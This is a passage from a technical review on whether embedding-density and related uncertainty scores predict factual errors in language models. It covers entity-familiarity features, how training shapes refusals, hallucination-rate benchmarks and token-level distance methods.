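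None of the studies cited here measured both a general-purpose model's accuracy and a density score on the same altered questions, so it is unknown how many of these correctly answered questions a density score would have flagged. One indirect clue comes from *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares how similarly two models arrange the same sentences in their embedding spaces. The similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, and 0.22 when it received the words in scrambled order.

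This suggests that a density score would change little when a sentence is reworded and a lot when it is scrambled. The size of the change would depend on the layer, because scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones in the first layer, and the gap appeared only deeper in the network.

### Wording that goes with wrong answers

If unusual spelling and tokens often do little harm, other features of a question may predict errors better. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for such features in 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question, and rated the question safe if GPT-4o got none wrong, borderline if it got one to three wrong, and risky if it got four or more wrong. They then used a language model to label each question's features, and a regression to estimate how strongly each feature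 was associated with risk, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specifics | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Words that refer back, such as "it" or "they" | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Names | 1.01 |
| Specialized subject | 1.00 |
| Clear purpose | 0.85 |
| Answerable | 0.33 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with higher risk. Suppose 20 percent of well-specified questions are risky, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by 2.38 gives a risk of about 37 percent for otherwise similar questions that lack specifics. Rare words would raise the risk only from 20 to about 22 percent.

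Rare words and specialized subjects, the features closest to novelty, had little or no association with errors. The largest risk came from missing specifics, which don't necessarily make a question look unusual. "When did the war end?" is short and plain, but doesn't identify the war. Complex clauses might sometimes produce an unusual embedding, but longer questions and those with more clauses were slightly less likely to lead to errors, other features being equal.

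These are associations for one model, which was two years old by 2026. The odds ratios in the table come from a version of the regression that doesn't adjust for the dataset, so a feature could look risky partly because it is common in a hard dataset. Watson and colleagues refitted their regression 13 times, leaving out one dataset each time, and the main features' associations with risk kept the same direction. The negation result is less reliable than its odds ratio suggests, because negation's simple correlation with risk was only 0.03.

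### Close variants and repeated tries

A density score changes smoothly, so questions with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score. It can therefore identify individual errors only if errors cluster, with a model failing most questions in one region and answering most correctly in another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this. The benchmark contains 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill and differ only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

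The five best models, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this stricter measure.

Repeated tries and close variants cause different problems for a density score. When a model answers a question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, the input is identical, so any score computed from it is too. The score might mark the question as risky, but only a score that uses the output could indicate which answer to distrust. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions with such mixed results, and the other half from questions that a model got wrong every time.

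Variants do change the input, but only slightly. Requiring four right answers to a single question lowered the top five models' average from 96.9 to 95.5 percent, and requiring all sixteen answers in a family to be right lowered it to 85.8 percent. If each model had failed on whole families at a time, the average for all sixteen answers would have stayed at about 95.5 percent. If failures on different variants had been unrelated, it would have been about 83.3 percent (the average after raising each model's single-question figure to the fourth power), which is much closer to the actual result. Among the top 12 models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any wrong answer had wrong answers to exactly one question.

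Suppose 20 of the 136 families each contain one question that a model gets wrong, and a score gives the same value to all four questions in a family. Even if the score ranked those 20 families above all the others, three quarters of the questions it flagged would be false alarms. Its AUROC would still be 0.94, because most of the right answers come from the other 116 families. A smooth score could therefore identify the families that contain errors without identifying which question in each family the model gets wrong.

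Three things limit how far this result applies to density scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one model had failed in earlier tests, so failures are more common in their data than in everyday use. Images accompany 58 percent of the questions, and misperceived images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, so most of these errors are unlike an invented birthday. The variants' embeddings may also lie further apart than their wording suggests.

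Different models often failed on the same variant of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three variants combined. A density score could help predict these errors if whatever made that variant hard also made its embedding unusual. But in about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or was misled by an altered puzzle's resemblance to a well-known one and solved the well-known one instead.

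### When strange input does break a model

Some strange inputs do ruin a model's answers, which is a fair point in favor of density scores. The evidence is strongest when the input is in a language the model was not built to handle. In the *Rainproof* experiments, the Spanish model's BLEU fell from 59.6 on Spanish to 15.7 on Catalan, and a Dutch model's from 62.4 on Dutch to 23.8 on Afrikaans. Given the Catalan for "That'll put you in danger", the Spanish model returned the Catalan sentence unchanged. T5's failure on Russian questions is another example.

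For these shifts, filtering by MD raised average BLEU from 50.1 over all inputs to 55.3 after removing 30.4 percent of them, whereas under domain shift the same method had lowered it. Filtering by perplexity still worked better, raising BLEU to 59.7 after removing 30.0 percent.

Badly fragmented tokens also break weaker models, as OLMo's results on TriviaQA show, and they do more harm to models without instruction tuning. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 text split into single characters, the output was close to gibberish, and less than a third of its words appeared in a list of common English words. They suggest that a base model treats the odd tokens as misspellings and imitates them, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently regardless of the request's style. A density score may therefore be more useful on a base model than on the chatbot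 built from it.

The evidence is mixed for typos, odd word order and translation into a major language. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements in these ways and tested how well ten models' internal states still separated the true from the false. They trained a new classifier on each kind of altered statement, so a poor result can't be blamed on a classifier that had only seen normal text. The separation got worse as the statements became less probable under the model. The same happened with the models' answers when they were asked directly whether a statement was true.

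Haller and colleagues' result is the best support for the objection among general-purpose models. It seems to conflict with the small losses that Yu and colleagues found for misspelled French, but the two studies differ in the task, the amount of noise and the measure of success. Haller and colleagues also measured novelty by perplexity instead of embedding distance, and compared averages for whole altered datasets. Their result shows that heavier alterations do more harm on average, but not that a model is more likely to misjudge the strangest statements within one altered dataset.

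## How models register unknown names and whether they decline to answer

A density score measures how unusual a whole text is for a model. Models also compute whether they recognize the person, film or place that a question names. In experiments, this kind of familiarity is more closely linked to false answers than embedding distance is. But a model's training determines whether it responds to an unknown name by inventing an answer or by saying that it doesn't know.

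### Directions for known and unknown names

The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything on their own. Concepts seem to correspond instead to directions, which are patterns across many of the numbers, and a model can use more directions than its embeddings have numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to split embeddings into such directions. It approximates each embedding x as

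x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that direction in this embedding, and b is a constant vector. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct x accurately while keeping almost all of the a's at zero, so each token activates only a few directions. They can often work out what a direction represents by reading the texts that activate it, and they call such a direction a feature.

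Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They collected almost 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and prompted Gemma 2, Google's open model, for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. They compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. They judged each feature by its worst result across the four kinds of name, to avoid features that worked only for, say, films.

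The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for Wilson Brown, an invented player, and for the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The invented names use ordinary words, and "20" is no stranger than "12", so rare spelling alone can't explain the difference. The features seem to respond to whether the whole name refers to something the model knows about. The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

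This link between novelty and error is closer than any density score has shown on trivia, but the study's design guaranteed part of it. Ferrando and colleagues classed names as known or unknown by whether the model answered correctly about them, and they left out borderline names, which made the two groups easier to separate.

### What changes when researchers alter the features

A feature could separate known from unknown names without having any effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the embedding while the model was processing a question:

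x_new = x + αd.

They applied this to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100 percent for every kind of name and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that the model had previously declined to answer. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name direction.

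The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base version of Gemma 2, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The later training apparently connected an existing marker for unknown names to declining to answer.

The features also affect recall. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads give more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction lowered the weight they gave even to known names.

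These interventions were very strong, however, adding vectors about twice as long as the embeddings. With no intervention, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, at 500 it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a meaningless word fragment. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments show that the features can cause refusals, but not how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

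Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors on questions the model does answer. The best predictor, found in an earlier Gemma chat model, tended to activate on text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer began separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The test covered films, cities and songs but not players, because the model declined almost every question about them.

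### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name and replied that it could find no record of such a person. They found a group of features that push the model toward saying it can't answer. The format of a conversation with a user is enough to activate these features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default, and features for known names and known answers suppress it.

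A question about Michael Jordan activates the suppressing features, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened the features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words suggesting uncertainty. But the circuit is probably only part of the explanation, because activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

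The circuit explains well one kind of false answer, in which the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. Recognition alone can be enough to switch off the refusal. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy had not written. Several of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without any intervention.

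Familiarity helped cause the error about Karpathy, since the model would probably have declined to answer about a less familiar name. A score that treats novelty as a warning would rank the question about Karpathy as the safer of the two, even though only that question led to a false statement.

### One direction among four thousand

Density scores computed from embeddings do badly on trivia even though the embeddings contain a clear signal about names. One reason is that ordinary variation along thousands of irrelevant directions can mask a relevant one.

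Suppose that embeddings vary along 4,000 independent directions, each with a variance of 1. Unknown names differ from known ones only by a shift of three standard deviations along a single direction. A score that reads this direction alone has an AUROC of 0.98. MD averages 4,000 for known names and 4,009 for unknown ones, because the shift adds 3² = 9. Ordinary variation along all the directions gives MD a standard deviation of about 89 in both groups, so its AUROC is only 0.53. In general, for a shift of δ standard deviations, the two AUROCs are

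Φ(δ/√2) for the single direction and Φ(δ²/√(16,000 + 4δ²)) for MD,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula is a close approximation. For MD to reach 0.98 as well, the shift would have to be almost 17 standard deviations.

The single-direction score has an advantage over density scores because researchers usually find the direction using examples of known and unknown names, while a density score needs only a collection of familiar texts.

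The result also depends on the assumption that the two groups differ along only one direction. If unknown names were shifted by three standard deviations along each of 100 directions, MD would rise by 900, about ten times its standard deviation, and would separate the groups almost perfectly. Whether a score computed from a whole vector can detect an unknown name therefore depends on how many directions the groups differ along.

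### Famous athletes and false biographies

In one family of models, the difference is widespread. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four versions of the Polish language model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that look like normal Polish names. Every question about a person asked in Polish who the person is and requested a one-sentence answer.

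Instead of a density score, Brzezinka used dispersion, meaning how evenly the activity within one layer is spread over its artificial neurons at the last token of the question. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²,

and the inverse participation ratio is IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ². If four neurons have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the IPR is 0.52, so the activity is about as concentrated as if 1/0.52, or roughly two, neurons shared it equally. If all four have equal shares, the IPR is 0.25. The second measure, entropy, is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ and rises as activity spreads out. The idea was that recalling a fact should activate a few neurons strongly, while inventing one should activate many weakly.

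The table gives the results for athletes, with AUROCs for the better of the two dispersion measures at its best layer. Brzezinka had each model answer every question five times and used a Claude model to grade the answers about famous athletes. The strict count includes only athletes for whom all five answers passed. The lenient count also requires five passes, but an answer can pass despite harmless omissions or being cut off by the length limit. The last column compares famous athletes included in the lenient count with those excluded from it.

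| Bielik model | Famous vs. invented | Famous vs. obscure | Correct of 42, strict | Correct of 42, lenient | Wrong vs. right among the famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0 | 6 | 0.829 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 2 | 16 | 0.748 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 10 | 24 | 0.748 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 19 | 33 | 0.681 |

Even the smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from the others almost perfectly, although the model answered no questions correctly by the strict standard. Accuracy rose steeply with model size, but the familiarity signal was already so strong that it could hardly improve. Comparing famous athletes with obscure ones is more convincing than comparing them with invented ones, because both groups have real names. Dispersion also separated obscure from invented athletes, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.82, so some of the difference between famous and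 invented names may come from how the names are written.

The smaller models typically identified a famous athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Dispersion did little to predict these errors. The fairly high values in the last column are weak evidence to the contrary, because Brzezinka searched dozens of layers for the best result, which produces high values even from random labels. In the comparison of famous and invented athletes, shuffling the labels and repeating the search gave an AUROC above 0.70 about one time in twenty. The last column covers half as many athletes, so chance could produce still higher values there, and the 0.829 depends on only six athletes whom the model described correctly.

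Computing dispersion requires no labelled examples, but Brzezinka used labels to choose the layer and the measure. The AUROCs also count a reversed ranking as a success, so someone using the method would have to find out whether high or low dispersion means "unknown". Choosing the layer and measure on half the athletes and testing on the rest still gave average AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.97. Results at individual layers were less stable. When Brzezinka clipped extreme activations more aggressively, the entropy measure's AUROC at the 1.5B model's chosen layer fell to 0.51, although the best layer still reached 0.91.

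### When recognizing a name predicts errors

Brzezinka concludes that dispersion detects familiarity but not factual reliability, and that semantic entropy is better at detecting errors. Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4.5B model, 0.83 for the 7B model and 0.87 for the 11B model.

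But those figures cover all 126 athletes, and the figures for dispersion in the last column cover only the 42 famous ones. The larger group makes the task easier for any score that recognizes famous names, because the models got essentially nothing right about the other 84 athletes. For the 11B model, the strict standard gives 19 right cases, all famous, and 107 wrong ones, of which 84 are obscure or invented and 23 are famous. A score that separated famous athletes from the rest perfectly but carried no other information would have an AUROC of

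(84 + 23/2) / 107 ≈ 0.89.

The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B model. In all three cases the result is higher than for semantic entropy, which used five answers per question.

This is the strongest case for using novelty to warn of factual errors. When questions mix famous names with names the model has never learned about, and the model tries to answer all of them, whether it recognizes the name is enough to predict most of the errors. The same score would be nearly useless if the questions were only about famous athletes. The AUROC of 0.89 depends on the mixture, as the pooled correlation did in the BBC experiment, but here the errors are factual.

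The results also limit what the calculation with 4,000 directions can explain, because dispersion detected unknown names even though it is computed from thousands of neurons at once. Brzezinka also found that the signal in the attention heads was spread over many heads. A density score fitted to identically worded questions about famous people might therefore detect unknown names too. The trivia benchmarks were a harder test for the density score because the questions varied and the reference set mixed famous and obscure subjects.

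Unfamiliar names can also disturb a model's judgement about other things. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were correct, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the location of SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom. Others used made-up names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

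The made-up statements generally led models to abandon more of the true statements they had accepted before than the fictional ones did, often more than half. Familiarity may not fully explain this difference. Models could also answer that a statement was neither true nor false, which Dies and colleagues counted as abandoning it, and a hundred nonsensical statements might encourage that answer. The abandoned statements often involved ambiguity, technical terms or obscure concepts, which suggests that the familiarity of the true statements also mattered.

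### The same unknown name, with and without a refusal

The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about people who were obscure or didn't exist, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. Gemma-4-12B, a Google model similar in size to the largest Bielik, received the same questions and declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones, and only 7 of the famous ones. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't fully explain why the Bielik models gave so few.

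These refusals change the relationship between novelty and error. Gemma-4-12B met the strict standard for 7 famous athletes and declined every time for another 7, which leaves 28 for whom at least one response failed. It declined every time for all but 14 of the obscure athletes. If the remaining athletes count as errors and consistent refusals count as safe, the error rate is 67 percent for famous athletes and at most 33 percent for obscure ones. A score that perfectly identified the obscure athletes would then predict errors with an AUROC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

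That figure is rough. Brzezinka counted Gemma's refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that had proved unreliable for Bielik, and the strict standard also fails some correct answers because the length limit cut them short. Many of the Polish athletes were also less familiar to Gemma than to Bielik. Still, the calculation illustrates the general problem that as a model gets better at declining questions about unknown names, a larger share of its remaining errors involve names it recognizes, as with Karpathy.

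### How training sets the response to unfamiliar questions

An experiment with an older model, Llama 2 7B, shows how developers can produce either behaviour. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into one that follows instructions. They proposed that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training examples, it learns the best guess that ignores the question:

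P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ).

The sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. P is a single set of answer probabilities applied to all these examples. If this is right, a fine-tuned model should default to P_unf on any unfamiliar question.

Their simplest test used the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. One model was trained on data in which the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and a second on data in which they were always B or C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

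Three models trained on TriviaQA behaved differently as the test questions became less familiar. The first, trained to give the correct answer to every training question, gave more wrong answers. The second, trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often instead. The third saw "I don't know" just as often in training, but with randomly chosen questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on familiarity. The number of refusals in the training data therefore mattered less than which questions they were paired with.

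Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points. When "I don't know" also scored −3, answering was better at any p above zero, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, answering was better only if p was above 0.6, and the model increasingly declined.

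Developers often use a second model to assign such rewards, and that model has the same weakness. When all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were true, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as true. For longer texts such as biographies, Kang and colleagues therefore trained reward models not to overrate unfamiliar claims, which made the models that wrote the texts more accurate.

For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues measured how "unfamiliar" a question was by having the base model answer it 12 times and counting the wrong answers. This count measures whether the model knows the answer, not how unusual the question looks. They also drew the test questions from the same collection as the training questions, so there was no shift in style or subject for a density score to detect.

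### How often current models guess

Leading models still differ greatly in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. The company Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, like Kalai and colleagues, that most benchmarks encourage guessing. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one to a hard question.

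Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports what the company calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only in part. As of late October 2026, it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

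The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can be used to work out how often the models were wrong overall. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it answered about 59 percent of all questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly, or roughly 69 percent of those it didn't get right. Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave over four times as many wrong answers.

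A model can also change how it responds when it doesn't know an answer, without knowing any less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures predate version 1.1 of the benchmark, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with the October figures for Gemini and Claude.

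These differences limit the usefulness of any warning based on what a model doesn't know. If a score perfectly identified the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, about 69 of every 100 questions flagged for Claude Fable 5.1 would have wrong answers. For Gemini 4 Argon, only 4 would, and the model would already have declined to answer or partially answered the other 96.

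## Measuring distance from correct answers instead of familiar inputs

The density scores that failed on TriviaQA measured how far an answer lay from other answers to trivia questions, whether or not those answers were true. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) measured the distance from the model's correct answers instead. On several datasets, their score predicted answer quality better than sequence probability did.

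The change also means that a high score no longer shows that the input is novel. A model can give a false answer to an ordinary question, and that answer may lie far from the model's correct answers.

### From tokens to a score

The method needs a set of training prompts, the model's own responses to them and a grade for each response. It has five steps:

1. Keep only the responses judged correct. For TriviaQA, CoQA, MMLU, GSM8k and SciQ, a set of science questions, this means an exact match with the known answer. For the other datasets, it means an AlignScore above 0.3.
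2. Take the embedding of every token in those responses at every layer, and fit one Gaussian per layer.
3. For a new response, compute the MD of each generated token at each layer, and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer, or 32 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Reduce these numbers to ten by principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces correlated numbers with a few combinations that keep most of their variation.
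5. Train a linear regression to predict the quality of a response from the ten numbers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the Gaussians on one part of the training data and train the regression on the rest, presumably because tokens used to fit a Gaussian lie misleadingly close to it. They then refit the Gaussians on all the training data. A second version uses RMD, which subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the tokens the model generates for a broad background set, whether or not those tokens are correct.

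Earlier scores averaged the embeddings first and then computed one distance. Reversing the order keeps information that averaging destroys. For tokens z₁ to zₙ with average z̄, and the same μ and Σ throughout,

average of MD(zᵢ) = MD(z̄) + average of (zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zᵢ − z̄).

The first term on the right is the distance of the averaged embedding. The second measures how much the tokens scatter around their average. In Hofmann and colleagues' toy example, familiar tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and strange ones lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the familiar tokens scatter around their two positions with a variance of 0.1 in every direction. A Gaussian fitted to them has a variance of 2.1 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and 0.1 across it. A familiar token at (1, 1) has an MD of 2/2.1, or about 1, and a strange token at (−1, 1) has an MD of 2/0.1 = 20.

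Fitting the Gaussian to tokens also helps with the benchmark's shortage of reference points. The new method used 5,000 TriviaQA training questions, which yield 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before filtering if the model's answers are about as long as the reference answers.

### What filtering for correct answers changes

A simple model shows why the filter can matter so much. Suppose that right and wrong answers form two clouds of the same shape, with centres a squared distance D² apart, and that a share r of the model's answers is right. A Gaussian fitted to all the answers has its centre between the two clouds, closer to the larger one. If we ignore the small change in its shape, the average MD of wrong answers exceeds that of right answers by

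(2r − 1) D².

With a Gaussian fitted only to right answers, the difference in distance between wrong and right answers is D², whatever the model's accuracy. The unfiltered distance keeps 80 percent of that difference when 90 percent of the answers are right, and none of it when half are right. When fewer than half are right, wrong answers look more typical than right ones.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared each token-level score with and without the filter. The filtered scores were consistently better, with the largest gains on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, where PRR rose by 0.2 to 0.3. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so a false answer may be what a model typically says. Distance from correct answers has a better chance of catching such errors than distance from typical answers, which should miss them.

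The comparison is the best evidence on why the new scores worked, because it changes only whether the reference answers are correct. If novelty alone had predicted the errors, removing the wrong answers from the reference set should have made little difference. The threshold for "correct" also mattered on MedQUAD, where an AlignScore cutoff of 0.3 worked much better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, or 0.8, which excluded some right ones.

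Whole-sequence distances still predicted errors poorly. With Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the PRRs of MD, RMD and RDE were mostly near or below zero, and using an inner layer didn't help. GSM8k was again the exception, but even there these scores did no better than sequence probability. Token-level distances beat the whole-sequence version of MD on every dataset except one made up of chat summaries, and they usually worked best in the middle layers.

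Averaging over many tokens should make a weak signal easier to detect. In 4,096 dimensions, the MD of a single token ordinarily varies with a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose the tokens of wrong answers have an MD that is 9 higher on average. If tokens varied independently, the average over four tokens would separate wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, but the average over 129 tokens, the typical length of a GSM8k solution, would reach 0.79. Neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the real benefit of averaging over more tokens must be smaller.

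Correct answers can also serve as the reference set without embeddings. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that records how uncertain a model is about each next token in outputs free of hallucinations. The method then flags a new output if its uncertainties don't fit that record.

### How well the supervised score works

The next table gives PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B on seven question-answering datasets. "Distance alone" is the regression on RMD from correct answers, and "both" adds sequence probability to that regression. The last column shows SAPLMA, an earlier method that trains a small neural network to predict correctness from embeddings without computing any distance. The calculation of these PRRs continues until every answer has been discarded, so they aren't directly comparable with those from the benchmark.

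| Dataset | Sequence probability | Distance alone | Both | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.522 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.082 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.388 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.112 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.490 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.481 |

On TriviaQA, where whole-sequence distances had been useless, the supervised distance reached 0.394. But sequence probability, which needs no labelled answers, reached 0.687 by itself, and adding the distance raised this only to 0.702. For trivia, the distance contains information about correctness, but the model's own confidence already provides nearly all of it. SAPLMA reached 0.522, so it extracted that information from the embeddings better than the distance did.

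The distance was more useful on long answers. It beat sequence probability by about 0.2 on MedQUAD and GSM8k, which fits the argument about averaging over many tokens. MMLU doesn't fit that argument, because the distance still did better there even though the model generated at most three tokens per question. The very high combined result on MMLU may be specific to Llama. With Gemma 2 9B, the combination scored 0.769 there, below the 0.784 for sequence probability alone. Adding the distance did help Gemma as well as Llama on the other two datasets, raising Gemma's PRR from 0.425 to 0.669 on GSM8k and from 0.187 to 0.368 on TruthfulQA.

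Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested the method on individual claims in longer texts written by Mistral 7B, which comes closer to testing for factual error in the strict sense. The supervised distance separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.647, slightly better than the claim's probability, at 0.620. A more refined probability score reached 0.716, and combining it with the distance gave 0.750. SAPLMA performed at chance, with 0.489.

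Computing these scores added 5 to 8 percent to the time a model takes to answer, compared with 315 to 700 percent for methods that generate several answers and compare them. The scores also need little labelled data. On most datasets, 200 to 500 graded answers gave results only slightly worse than 2,000 to 5,000 did.

None of this is good evidence that novel inputs lead to errors, because the distances come from the tokens of the answer, and the reference set contains answers to questions from the same collection as the test questions. An unusual question can affect the score, since the embedding of each generated token depends on the question before it, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from differences between the answers.

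The regression makes the result even harder to interpret as support for novelty, because it can give each of its ten inputs a positive or negative weight, whichever fits the graded answers. If correct answers lay further out than wrong ones at some layer, the regression could treat distance at that layer as a sign of correctness. A density score that ranks answers backwards would then appear to work, even though the theory behind density scores predicts that wrong answers lie further out.

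A fairer test of distance itself leaves out the regression. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the unsupervised token-level RMD among its baselines, with three small Gemma and Llama models on six datasets. The RMD's AUROC averaged 0.55 over the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 0.69 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but 0.43 on Natural Questions and 0.41 on TruthfulQA, both worse than guessing. These results suggest that much of the supervised score's success comes from learning how to use the distances, though they may depend on the choice of layer, which Vazhentsev and colleagues found to matter.

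*PARALLAX* (2026) reports a similar contrast among methods that read a model's internal states. On HaluBench, a collection of newly generated answers, two classifiers trained on labelled examples reached AUROCs of about 0.91, while every method without labels scored near chance. But on a second collection, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, with or without labels.

### What happens on a dataset left out of training

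A score trained on graded answers may learn patterns that hold only for one dataset. To check this, Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained the combined score on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested it on the one left out. They did not test it on TriviaQA this way. The table gives the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Sequence probability | Both, trained on the same dataset | Both, trained on other datasets |
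|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

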